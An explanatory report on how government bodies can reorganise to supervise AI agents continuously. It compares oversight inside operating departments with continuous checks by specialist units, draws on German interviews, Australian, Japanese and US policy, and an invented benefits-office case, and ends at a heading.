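# How public bodies can reorganise to supervise AI agents continuously

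## How public bodies supervise software, and what AI agents change

Public-sector oversight of AI agents is how ministries, agencies, state offices and municipalities check the agents they use in their own work. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes a series of actions with software tools, without a person directing each step. Some governments already use them. Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and Ukraine's Diia.AI lets people request an income certificate in a chat window and delivers it to their government account, according to *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, a November 2026 trade-press report by Biometric Update.

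Governments mostly check software at set times, such as before launch or in a yearly audit, and assign the checks to offices separate from daily operations. They did not design these controls for AI agents, which act all day and often access the records of several departments. Officials and researchers disagree about how public bodies should reorganise to keep up with them.

### Who checks software, and at what moments

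A department that wants to introduce new software has to deal early on with compliance units, the separate offices that check or approve other departments' projects. They usually cover data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility (whether people with disabilities can use the service). *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025), which draws on interviews with six German officials, found that these units often stand alone in the organisation and can veto a project. EU law requires this separation for data protection. The project team goes to the units when a new project starts, the software takes in a new kind of data, a prototype moves to its next stage or a developer adds a feature. A check tied to such an event is an event-triggered approval. Once the unit has agreed, people generally don't treat oversight as a continuing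 job.

In British practice, every project has a board above the project team, a senior responsible owner to whom everyone working on the project ultimately answers, and people who provide assurance, a second check on whether the project is sound. The UK government governs projects through a business case, the document that justifies the spending. This kind of board oversees a project only while it lasts.

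How fixed the moments are is easiest to see in the British service assessment, in which a panel measures a digital service against the 14 points of a national standard. The environment department holds one at the end of each trial phase: alpha, when the team tries out prototypes, then private beta with invited users, then public beta. Defra's *Service assessments* makes these compulsory for any service in which people submit personal information that changes a government record. If the service is likely to handle more than 100,000 transactions a year, the panel comes from across government. The assessment has teeth, too, since Department for Education's *Standards and assurance* lists it as a condition of spending approval from the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government. But a service in "continuous improvement", or one that merely gains new features, needs no further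 assessment. A rebuild or a large change in the team reopens the matter, and new groups of users may. (The German officials did count new features as a trigger, so practice varies on the very point that matters most for software that keeps changing.)

Auditors are the last to check the work. In what accountants call the three lines, described in ICAEW's *Unpicking the three lines*, one group does the work, another sets standards and monitors compliance, and internal audit independently assesses the risks. Internal auditors still report to the head of their department, but national audit offices do not. Their founding text, *The Lima Declaration* (1977) of their international organisation, INTOSAI, insists on that independence. INTOSAI's members accepted in 1977 that an audit can rarely cover everything, so they work from samples. They report annually and can report important findings sooner.

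The declaration also compares auditing an action before it happens with auditing it afterwards. An audit office that checks beforehand can prevent damage, but this creates an excessive amount of work and blurs who is responsible. An audit afterwards leaves responsibility with the people who acted and may recover the loss, but the damage has already happened. INTOSAI made the later audit indispensable and left the earlier one to each country. Requiring an official to approve each step an AI agent takes would involve the same trade-off, with far more steps to check.

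### Why checking each output no longer suffices

"AI" in government covers systems that need quite different kinds of checking. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five classes. It puts systems in separate classes when a technical difference between them changes what officials, auditors or citizens can do.

Hand-coded systems follow rules that a programmer wrote. The platforms that decide eligibility for benefits in Florida, Texas and California are hand-coded, and they failed mostly because someone had coded rules wrongly. A checker can read the rules, but thousands of them interact and no one can keep track of them all. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but an expert can still inspect the result. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a glass-box statistical model scores families from 1 to 20 for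 the risk of child abuse or neglect, and auditors can see which factors raise the score. Even experts cannot understand black-box systems, such as deep neural networks, by inspecting them, so they have to test the systems' behaviour from outside.

General-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are black boxes that an outside company has usually trained for no particular task. One example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city deployed without enough testing on local law. It gave business owners the false advice that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

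Agentic systems, the fifth class, are general-purpose systems with the means to act. Rystrøm and colleagues offer Estonia's Bürokratt as an early vision of one: it began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are adding a language model that can query the state's databases to answer a complex question. The long-term plan is for it to coordinate the agents of different agencies. (The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents working together, a distinction drawn in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. A single agent is enough to raise the problems described here.)

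When software produces a single output, such as a score, a classification or a chatbot's answer, a person can in principle review it before it takes effect. An agent works in a loop, taking a step, reading the result and using it to choose the next step. It may change several records before there is a final output to review. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step of a ten-step task has a 1% chance of error, and the errors are independent, about one task in ten will contain a mistake.

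The useful time for a person to intervene is therefore before the agent finishes, either when someone decides which tools and records it may access or just before a step that is hard to undo. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that governments have to shift from judging single decisions after the fact to monitoring the process while it runs, with the ability to step in. Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia argues similarly in IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence* that an organisation now has to ask whether anyone authorised the action and whether it stayed within approved limits, as well as whether the output is correct.

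Continuous oversight here means watching an agent's actions throughout its use, with someone able and authorised to step in. It does not require a person to watch every step. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations, some of them public bodies, across 11 countries. None of the organisations gave its agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a checkpoint, where a person reviews or approves its work before it continues, and they mostly used agents for structured tasks where mistakes are limited or reversible.

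### The five oversight tasks

Schmitz and colleagues divide the oversight of an agent into five tasks: distributed implementation, visibility, evaluation, security and auditing. They do not sort the tasks by when each one ends, but their descriptions allow it, and sorting them this way shows that a body that checks only at launch can complete few of them.

Evaluation fits the old pattern best. It means testing, before deployment, whether the whole system does its particular task well, preferably by comparing it with how people do the job now and with help from the staff who do it. General scores for the underlying language model are a poor substitute. In this account evaluation ends at launch, although a change of model or task would be a good reason to repeat it. A body that supervises software only at launch relies on evaluation more than on any other task, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn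 that no existing evaluation accurately captures what agents can do in administrative work. Agents' abilities are uneven in ways that are hard to predict, so passing a test before launch is weaker evidence for an agent than for a benefits calculator.

An agent has many interacting parts that often belong to different units, a familiar problem known as distributed implementation. An agent that answers customers' questions may need the IT department, the customer service department and whoever controls the data. Somebody has to decide who is responsible for each part. That can be done before launch, but the units also have to keep talking to each other afterwards.

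Visibility means knowing which agents an organisation has and what they are doing. It requires a register describing each system, which staff can fill in before launch, and real-time monitoring, which starts at launch and lasts as long as the agent runs. Security also requires work both before and after launch. A team can map threats and stage attacks on the system in advance, but people will still try to trick the live agent into ignoring its instructions or leaking data.

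Finally, outside auditors confirm that the visibility, evaluation and security work meets proper standards. Because they review work already done, most auditing should happen at intervals after launch. Schmitz and colleagues noted in 2025 that no well-established audit framework for agents existed.

### One faulty update

In an invented but realistic case, a benefits office uses an agent to answer claimants' enquiries and update their case records. Singapore has already tested an agent that guided applicants through a mock application for social assistance, and Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama mention a government agent that sorts incoming correspondence and works out which legal provisions apply.

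A claimant writes that her adult son is away on a three-month training course. She asks whether this affects her housing support. The agent then does the following:

1. It classifies the message as a change of circumstances and opens her case record.
2. It records that the son has left the household.
3. The office's older payment software picks up the new entry, recalculates her support for a smaller household and lowers the next payment.
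4. The agent sends her a courteous and accurate explanation of the rules on temporary absence, and closes the enquiry.

The agent makes the mistake in the second step but still gives the right answer in the fourth, so a supervisor who reads a sample of its answers will find nothing wrong with this one.

Suppose the office checked the agent thoroughly before launch and has not checked it since. If the office keeps an activity log (the record of what the agent did, with which data and tools, and under whose authority), the log will contain the faulty update, but nobody is assigned to read it. A caseworker would notice the changed household details only on opening the file, and has no reason to do so because the enquiry is closed. The data protection unit approved the use of this kind of data months ago. The cybersecurity unit would regard the update as a permitted action by an account with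 valid credentials. The project board has moved on to another project. An auditor might sample the case next year. The claimant will probably be the first to notice the error, when less money arrives. If the agent misreads every message of this type, the office may receive many complaints before anyone connects them.

Stopping the agent is harder than noticing the fault. The caseworker can correct one record but has no authority to suspend the system. IT staff can withdraw the agent's access, but they do not know the benefit rules and no alarm has gone off. Compliance units can veto projects, but they have no project to review. In practice, the complaint has to reach a manager senior enough to switch the agent off.

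To the outside world, the government answers for the error. INTOSAI's members hold it fully and solely responsible for what it does, and it cannot excuse itself by citing an auditor's report. It is much less clear who answers for the error inside the office, because the benefits department makes the decisions, IT runs the system, a company supplied the model, and the senior responsible owner delivered a project that passed its checks. Each can point to the approval in its defence. Rystrøm and colleagues describe this as responsibility moving from discrete moments of decision to a continuing process, where it is harder to attach an outcome to a person.

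Australia has tried to close these gaps with rules. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* of June 2026 requires federal agencies to make people accountable for their agents' decisions and ensure that people can intervene. Its guidance recommends real-time monitoring and human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions. The Digital Transformation Agency also wants agencies to be able to halt an agent quickly and restore the last safe state. These measures would have given the claimant someone to complain to and the office a way to undo the damage. It is less certain that they would have caught the update, because a change to a household entry is reversible and an agency could easily class it as routine. The monitoring would have needed a rule such as "hold any change that lowers a payment", which someone who knows benefits would have had to think of.

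### What governments have in place

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* provides the broadest count of existing checks. Of 36 member countries, 14 require a risk assessment before a public body deploys an AI system, 12 have internal review committees that oversee AI use, and 11 audit systems after deployment. The data cover 2023 and 2024. They exclude Germany, where Schmitz and colleagues did their interviews, and the United States, where federal agencies work under their own AI rules, because neither country took part.

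Checks before launch are slightly more common than checks after it, by three countries. The OECD suggests this is because a risk assessment fits into existing approval and purchasing procedures, with their templates and sign-offs. More importantly, each of the three controls was absent in most countries. The examples also vary in strength. Canada's impact assessment is mandatory, and departments publish the results. Luxembourg's committee encourages and supports agencies, but the OECD warns that a committee's effect depends on whether it can make or enforce decisions. The example for audits after deployment is Türkiye, which aims to establish an auditing mechanism.

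In the same survey, only three countries (Australia, Canada and Estonia) require their agencies to record AI uses in a central repository, so most governments could not readily list the agents they run. Only 8 of 36 countries have mechanisms for citizens to give feedback or complain about AI in government, which is a weak safeguard in the benefits case if the claimant is the one who finds the error.

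These numbers cover AI of all kinds, date from when agents were new, and show whether a control exists, not whether it works. Some countries have acted since. Australia, for example, updated its policy in late 2025 to require impact assessments for certain uses and to set expectations for ongoing monitoring. But in September, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) wrote in *Governing with agentic AI* that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe and trustworthy. The group's members come from governments in different parts of the world, and it works under the OECD's forum of senior digital officials.

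There are four proposals for supervising AI agents. Schmitz and colleagues would move much of the oversight to the departments that deliver the service, so that the staff whose work the agent takes on also supervise it. Others would keep the specialist compliance units but replace their one-off approvals with checks that continue for as long as the agent runs. Supporters of independent review want the system examined by people who neither built nor run it, and who do not answer to those who do. A more radical group, which draws on *Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), would leave most of the supervision to software. Their reason is that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace with machines, as *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues.

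## The case for moving oversight into operating departments

Schmitz and colleagues begin by noting that ministries and agencies divide their work among specialised units, including compliance units, and that these units deal with one another mostly through formal procedures. Public bodies may have copied this arrangement from similar organisations without asking whether it suited them.

### What it costs to consult a separate unit

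Consulting a compliance unit takes time, because someone has to write up the case and the unit has to understand it while the work waits. This is tolerable with conventional software because few events call for a consultation, but an agent produces such events all day. As an invented example, suppose the agent in the benefits office handles 300 enquiries a day and takes ten steps on each. If one step in a hundred raises a question about data, security or the rules, that agent alone requires 30 consultations a day. Schmitz and colleagues write that the frequency of events "exponentiates" the cost of communication between operating staff and compliance units, which they already consider prohibitive. They give no numbers, but the argument only requires consultations to increase in proportion to events.

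They conclude that separate teams and event-triggered approvals probably cannot guarantee continuous oversight by themselves, so responsibility has to move towards the operating departments whose work the agent assists. Most of their interviewees supported this view. They also argue that watching and evaluating an agent takes knowledge of the subject as well as the technology. For example, a technician can see that the agent changed a household record, but it takes a caseworker to know whether a three-month training course counts as leaving home. Their other reason is that agents cross departmental boundaries, and a department with no expertise of its own would need outside units to mediate whenever something went wrong. Somebody at the centre still has to coordinate, because no single department controls everything an agent touches.

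The argument from volume has a gap, because 3,000 steps a day are too many for caseworkers as well. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, assumes that no accountable official can review agents' acts one by one. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, likewise treats continuous human oversight of every agent workflow as impractical at scale. Moving oversight into the department doesn't reduce the number of actions, but it can make each check quicker, because a caseworker already knows the rules and needn't explain the case to a stranger. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how much time this would save. The move also lets the people who know which mistakes hurt claimants choose which actions to check.

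Accountability is a reason to move oversight into operating departments regardless of volume. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that a bureaucracy is legitimate only if people can trace what it does to officials who answer for it, and through them to elected politicians. Software cannot take an official's place in that chain, because penalties don't work reliably on a system whose operator can rewrite or delete its memory. Responsibility therefore has to stay with people. But it is unfair to blame people for work they could not check, so the staff whose work AI assists must be able to verify that the AI functions correctly. They also need real discretion, or they become what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a machine they could not control.

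Schmitz and Bryson think staff can do this checking without understanding how the model works internally, by comparing its inputs with its outputs. If a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, a reader can check those points against the documents. This is convincing for software with a single output, but the benefits agent sent the claimant an accurate letter after entering the wrong household size. Staff can verify an agent's work this way only if they treat every record it changed as part of its output.

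### Six interviews in German agencies

The evidence for the proposal comes from a literature review and six interviews, which Chris Schmitz and colleagues presented at a research workshop in Vienna in July 2025. Schmitz, then a doctoral researcher, interviewed officials from six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal) in February and March of that year. He recruited them in class and by email from a certificate course on AI in the public sector, which he organised but did not teach. Most people on the course did not volunteer, often because of concerns about information security or privacy.

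The interviews were semi-structured, so Schmitz could adapt his prepared questions. Each lasted about half an hour, online and in German. He asked how the agency starts digital projects, who approves them, how departments coordinate, how staff test and monitor AI, and what would have to change for agents. The officials saw their transcripts straight after the call, and none asked for a correction. All three researchers then analysed the material by open coding, which means labelling passages with themes as they come up instead of using a fixed list. The coding was only partly open, because the researchers drew on their literature review to find the themes and had a hypothesis in advance.

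Schmitz and colleagues report six findings. Two concern separate compliance units and event-triggered approvals. A third is that agencies had well-established oversight only where a statute required it, and they say no specific law covered AI systems in Germany at the time. Most agencies therefore handled AI through their ordinary procedures for digital projects. Few had AI-specific rules on matters such as logging, and only one official mentioned an AI oversight body with formal authority. If agencies build only the oversight that the law requires, few will move it into their operating departments unprompted.

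The fourth finding is that approval is often adversarial. Compliance staff rarely take part in development, and a project may go through several slow rounds of redefinition before they approve it. Some officials admitted to "self-censorship", cutting back a project before the compliance unit saw it. Schmitz and colleagues count this as a fault of the present system, and it is one when a team drops a useful feature to avoid an argument. But a team may also drop personal data it never needed, which is what data protection law intends. The published findings do not distinguish between these cases.

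The fifth finding, limited staff capacity, is the most awkward for the proposal. Officials described low digital skills and heavy workloads outside the digital units, where staff tend to see new duties as a burden. The duties they named include overseeing digital tools that work imperfectly and devising measures for evaluating models, and Schmitz and colleagues would give these staff more of both.

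The sixth finding is that officials who worked across the usual boundaries reported more successful projects and smoother approvals. Some belonged to cross-functional steering teams, which involve compliance specialists in managing a project, and others to informal networks of AI specialists from many units. One official credited such arrangements with "unlocking the potential" of many projects.

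The six interviews show that some German project teams shrink their plans in anticipation of a veto, and how this happens. The officials came from three levels of government, so a single unusual office is unlikely to explain all the findings. But the sample is too small to show how common any of this is. The officials were volunteers from a course on AI, and they knew the interviewer. Schmitz and colleagues do not say whether any of them worked in a compliance unit, so the complaints about adversarial approval may give only one side of the dispute. To protect confidentiality, the researchers published no quotations attributed to individual participants. They also did not assess saturation, the point at which further interviews stop yielding new themes, and they warn against applying the results directly to other countries.

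The interviews are also better evidence about existing structures than about agents. The questions on agents were hypothetical, and one was somewhat leading, since it asked how governance "would need to change". Nobody compared a department that supervised its own agent with one that relied on a separate unit. The evidence that the steering teams succeeded comes from people who took part in them, and it concerns digital projects in general.

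### What moves and what stays central

Schmitz and colleagues want oversight spread through the organisation but coordinated from the centre, and liken this to a matrix organisation. In a matrix, an employee answers to two people, typically a manager who runs the service and a senior specialist who sets professional standards. An engineer in a car company might answer to the head of one car model for deadlines and to the chief engineer for design quality.

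The operating department would take over day-to-day supervision and much of the work of deciding what good performance means, which depends on knowing the service. Specialist departments within the existing structure could handle testing before launch and occasional audits, which need technical expertise more than daily contact with the work. The centre would coordinate agents that work across departments. Data protection would stay separate, as the law requires.

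Schmitz and colleagues draw this arrangement as a simple diagram and do not specify who reports to whom. In a typical matrix, the person overseeing the benefits agent would report to the head of benefits for her ordinary work and to a central AI specialist for how she supervises the agent. These two will eventually disagree. The head of benefits may want the agent running at the end of the month, when enquiries peak, while the specialist wants it switched off. A public body that adopts a matrix has to decide in advance which of them prevails.

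The table compares this arrangement with a standalone compliance unit. The right-hand column fills in some details that Schmitz and colleagues leave open.

| | Standalone compliance unit | Matrix arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Where overseers work | In a separate office | In the operating department, with specialists at the centre |
| When they get involved | At a new project, new data, a new stage or a new feature | Throughout the agent's use |
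| What they know best | One field, such as data protection or security | The service and the people who use it |
| What they can stop | A project that needs approval | A single action or the running agent |
| Whom they answer to | The head of their own unit | A department manager and a central specialist |
| Main weakness | They see little of the daily work | They may want the agent to keep running |

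Schmitz and colleagues do not want to move all oversight into the departments. Some probably has to remain central, because staff who both use an agent and oversee it may let the technology shape their own decisions. These interviews cannot show how well people supervise machines, or how fairly they judge a system their own department depends on.

### An invented post in the benefits office

An integrated governance role combines operational work with assigned duties and authority for overseeing an agent. The following example shows what such a role might look like in the office that mishandled the claimant's housing support.

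The agent supervisor is an experienced caseworker who spends half her week on her own cases and half on the agent. A deputy covers for her when she is away. The office has set the agent to hold every change to a household record until she or the deputy approves it. About 20 of the 300 daily enquiries involve such a change, and reviewing them takes an hour at three minutes each. She then picks 15 closed enquiries at random and reads their activity logs to check what the agent changed as well as what it wrote. Once a week she also compares the totals with the previous week's. She would look closer if, for example, the number of people leaving households rose suddenly.

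One morning the queue contains the case of the claimant whose son is away on a course. The log shows the claimant's message beside the proposed change, from two adults in the household to one. The supervisor knows that under the office's rules a temporary absence doesn't count as moving out, so she rejects the change. She then searches the log for other messages about courses, hospital stays and work away from home, and finds and corrects nine similar changes that her deputy approved the week before.

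Ten cases suggest a fault in the agent, so she suspends its household changes, and caseworkers handle them by hand. She can suspend a single kind of action or the whole agent without asking anyone, but she cannot lift the suspension alone. The central specialist has to confirm that the fault is gone, and the head of benefits has to agree. The office made pausing easier than restarting because a needless pause adds a few hours of work, while a missed fault lowers people's payments.

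The case then goes to the central specialist, who supports several departments. The specialist finds that the agent treats any absence as a departure, tests a correction on old cases, and checks whether agents in other departments make the same mistake. The supervisor would also have called the data protection unit if she had found leaked personal data, or the cybersecurity unit if she had suspected an attack. A few times a year, the specialist reviews a sample of the changes that the supervisor and her deputy approved. This review would have exposed the deputy's nine errors even if the supervisor had missed them.

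The supervisor trained for a week before taking the post. She learned which records and tools the agent can reach, how it tends to fail and how to pause it. She also practised on old cases with deliberate errors, to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. Several of these arrangements follow IMDA, which recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, regular audits of the human oversight itself, and training that preserves employees' basic professional skills. Preserving those skills is a good reason for the supervisor to keep half her own caseload.

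The post works only up to a certain scale. If the office expanded the agent to 3,000 enquiries a day, the same rule would produce 200 held changes, which would take ten hours to check. The office would have to hire more supervisors or hold fewer changes, and to hold fewer it would need evidence about which ones it could safely let through.

### Tools that a caseworker can use

The supervisor could not do this job with a log written for software engineers. Schmitz and colleagues propose three principles for designing oversight tools for the public sector.

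Tools should let an organisation divide the work between technical teams and subject experts. Existing products often combine live supervision of an agent's cases with later technical analysis in one interface, but public bodies usually give these jobs to different people. In the benefits office, the supervisor needs the queue of held changes, and the central specialist needs error rates and a history of the agent's versions.

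When staff without technical training supervise an agent live, developers should design the controls with them. The controls should use the terms and logic of the staff's own work, so that a caseworker doesn't have to work out what a chart of failed database calls means for a claimant. Schmitz and colleagues connect this to accountability, since an office can hardly hold a caseworker responsible for an action it presented in a form she could not understand.

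The remaining principle is not to assume that an oversight tool can observe the whole process, because many public services still run on a patchwork of ageing software and manual steps. The tool should pass cases to a person where automatic checks fall short. In the housing case, the older payment software lowered the payment, not the agent. A rule to hold any change that lowers a payment would be more precise, but it would work only if the oversight tool could monitor the payment software. The invented office therefore holds all household changes, which takes more of the supervisor's time, and relies on her to know how they affect payments.

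Schmitz and colleagues offer these principles as advice drawn from their interviews and reading, and they did not build or test such a tool.

### Posts and duties that already exist

Australia has gone furthest in writing such duties into policy. The current version of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. With some exceptions, it binds all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government. The DTA's accompanying *Standard for accountability* requires every AI use within the policy's scope to have an "accountable use case owner", who assesses the system's likely impact, monitors and evaluates it regularly, and repeats the assessment when necessary. Each agency registers these owners with a senior accountable official, who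 must tell the DTA about high-risk uses. The agency also sends its whole register to the DTA every six months.

This resembles a matrix in that a named owner is responsible for each system while a more senior official has an overview of them all. An agency can split the owner's role between its business and technology areas, and the standard recommends involving the technology side. The Digital Transformation Agency itself similarly makes the owner of the IT system and an executive sponsor for the particular AI use jointly responsible for monitoring. But the Australian owner differs greatly from the invented supervisor. Regular monitoring can mean a quarterly review, and the owner can delegate the work, so a senior manager could hold the title without ever opening an activity log. The standard's list of duties also does not include a power to halt the system.

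Japan is placing more of the responsibility on individual users. On 20 October 2026 its Digital Agency began rolling out agents to ministries on a shared platform called Gennai. The programme is meant to reach about 180,000 officials, who can also build their own agents. Mynavi News' *政府職員18万人がAIエージェントを自作へ、デジタル庁「源内」は何ができる？* (2026) describes a standard that divides the duties among three groups. Users must check the output and make the decisions themselves. Administrators in each ministry track use and cost and apply safety measures. The platform's developers separate access rights, manage changes, deal with vulnerabilities and keep an audit trail.

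The Japanese programme also lets experienced officials record the expertise on which the case for departmental oversight rests. They can write down their procedures, criteria and exceptions as a "skill" that agents follow, and share it with other ministries. A benefits expert could record the rule on temporary absence once and spare every other office the same mistake, though a wrong rule would spread just as easily. The programme is still a trial, and the government will decide about full use from the 2027 fiscal year.

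Elsewhere the idea exists mainly as guidance or intention. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that organisations deploying AI should have designated oversight roles. According to the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the country's framework advises tying each agent to a person or department that authorises its actions. The US State Department was still exploring agents in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). One possible use was relocating diplomats and their families, which involves dozens of systems. Amy Ritualo, the department's acting chief data and AI officer, wanted employees to understand that they own an agent's actions and outcomes. She also wanted a way to monitor what an agent decides and why. Without such monitoring, employees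 would do little more than take the blame for an agent's mistakes.

The real post whose title sounds closest to the invented one is at the Library of Congress in Washington. Natalie Buda Smith, the Library's director of digital strategy, described an "AI ops" role at a conference in October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The role exists because staff who build AI applications on the Library's platforms need someone to do the operational work.

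The Library of Congress' *AI Operations Specialist Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2026), posted in January, advertised a permanent, full-time job for a data scientist at $143,913 to $187,093 a year. The specialist restates colleagues' problems as technical ones, reports on the results of AI trials, writes shared standards, and advises on data security. The specialist works in the chief information officer's office and reports to the director of digital strategy, with additional direction from the leader of the responsible AI programme. The post resembles that of the central specialist in the benefits illustration because its holder helps other departments without working in one, and the notice mentions no authority to pause a system.

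Buda Smith also said that more employees take part in AI experiments when the Library builds them into normal work instead of adding them as extra duties. That approach may ease the resentment the German officials described, although running an experiment is more appealing than checking a queue of held changes every morning. Even well-designed duties take working hours. At the same conference, an Agriculture Department official called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because his agency no longer had the resources.

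## The case for keeping specialist units and making their checks continuous

A public body can also leave authority over AI agents with its specialist cybersecurity, privacy, procurement and risk offices. Their one-off approvals would become checks that continue for as long as an agent runs.

### Why officials want to extend existing structures

Security agencies have made the fullest case. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. Agents are software running on networked hardware, so they face many of the same threats as other IT systems. Organisations already know how to limit each account's access, layer their defences, monitor activity and respond to incidents. As AI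 spreads through everyday software, AI risks also become harder to distinguish from other risks, so a separate AI security office would probably spend much of its time arguing with the cybersecurity office about which of them should handle a given risk.

Jennifer Franks, acting chief technology officer of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, takes a similar view. She advises looking at an agent from a cybersecurity perspective, as an identity that can exercise authority, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Agencies have long experience of deciding what an employee's account may do and closing it when the employee leaves.

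The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that sets management rules for federal agencies, is mainly worried about bureaucracy. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), told agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* to use and scale their existing tools and processes for AI governance whenever possible "to avoid the creation of additional bureaucracy". In the White House announcement of the new rules, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing.

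Specialists are also scarce. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, Langevin (2026) argues that governance boards and risk assessments cannot work without people who understand both the technology and the agency's mission. If a ministry has three people who can test agents and thirty departments that want to use agents, it can't put a tester in each department, but a central unit can serve them all.

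Bill English supports making the checks continuous. He is chief information officer and chief AI officer for the inspector general of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology and manages buildings for the US government. MeriTalk reported that he said at an event in July 2026 that agencies should keep their annual security assessments but are "in trouble" if those are the only ones they do, because AI systems change within weeks.

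English's position only partly fits the proposal. He also said that agencies cannot leave AI security to their cybersecurity teams, and that everyone up to the executives needs to understand it. He wants continuous checks because AI systems keep changing, not because agents act all day, and he called agentic AI overhyped. A unit could largely satisfy him by retesting an agent whenever the supplier replaces the underlying model, without looking at what the agent does to individual records.

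### How the US rules work

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, set the rules for federal agencies under President Biden. A memorandum from OMB director Russell Vought, M-25-21, replaced it in April 2025 and kept most of its structure.

Every agency has a chief AI officer, who may be an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. The officer keeps the agency's list of AI uses, sets up the monitoring of important systems and promotes the adoption of AI. The roughly two dozen largest agencies must also have a governance board, though an existing committee can serve as the board. An official at the level of deputy secretary chairs it, and its members come from offices such as IT, cybersecurity, budget, law, privacy and civil rights. In 2024,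 OMB required the full board to meet at least twice a year, but Vought set no minimum.

The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. Vought presumes that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for deciding whether someone keeps a benefit. He also tells agencies to consider risks from decisions that nobody notices, such as those AI makes in background tasks, and the faulty household update in the benefits office was one of these.

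If a US federal agency wanted to use the benefits agent, it would have to go through these steps:

1. The agency enters the agent in its inventory of AI uses, which it updates at least once a year and publishes.
2. The agency tests the agent and writes an impact assessment. This covers the agent's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its cost, and a schedule for reassessing it.
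3. A reviewer from within the agency, who took no part in developing the agent, looks for gaps in the assessment.
4. An official receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment to accept the risk.
5. After launch, the agency monitors the agent, trains the staff who operate it, and gives claimants a chance to appeal to a person where appropriate.

The reviewer's comments go on file, but Vought gives the reviewer no veto. He also encourages agencies to let the official accountable for the work's results accept the risk. In the benefits office, that could be the head of benefits. The specialists would then design the process and comment on the agent, while the operating department decided whether to run it. This avoids the adversarial approvals the German officials described, but it leaves the decision to someone who may badly want the agent.

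The chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid. OMB used the same words for this test in 2024, under Biden, though Langevin regards the current test as more permissive.

The other way to avoid the minimum requirements is to run a pilot, which is a new exemption. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. The agency still has to apply the requirements where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. Vought does not say how large or long a pilot may be.

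This matters more for agents than for older kinds of AI. In a survey of more than 200 federal technology executives, 53% of agencies were exploring or planning pilots of agents, while 15% were deploying them or had already done so, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026). If those plans go ahead, the exemption for pilots could for a time cover more agents than the rules do, even though a pilot that handles real claims can reduce someone's payment.

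### Did the 2025 rules end continuous monitoring?

Langevin describes the change between the two memoranda as a move from continuous monitoring to periodic reassessment. The texts only partly support this.

| After launch | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing monitoring | Yes, to detect declining performance and changes in the effect on rights and safety | Yes, to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system, its data or its context |
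| Human review | At least once a year, and after significant changes | Periodic, where feasible, with no minimum frequency |
| Testing | A new real-world test at each review | Testing where feasible |
| Who takes part in the review | Must include someone who neither developed nor operates the system | No such requirement after launch |
| If the agency cannot reduce the risk enough | It must stop using the AI | It must stop using the AI |

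Both memoranda require ongoing monitoring combined with periodic reviews by people. Vought removed the annual minimum for those reviews and the requirement for an uninvolved reviewer after launch, so Langevin is right that agencies now have more freedom to decide how often and how thoroughly they look. But the duty to monitor remains, and Langevin also lists it among the practices that the two memoranda share. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises what stayed the same, which is a fair reading of the general structure.

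Neither version requires anyone to follow an agent's work hour by hour. The 2024 monitoring duty also suited the benefits case poorly because it focused on decline and change. If the agent has misread temporary absences since its first day, its performance has not declined. The yearly review might have found the fault through its new real-world test, but possibly very late. If the agent got two of its 20 daily household changes wrong, the office would have 500 faulty records after a year of about 250 working days.

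### How one agency organises its checks

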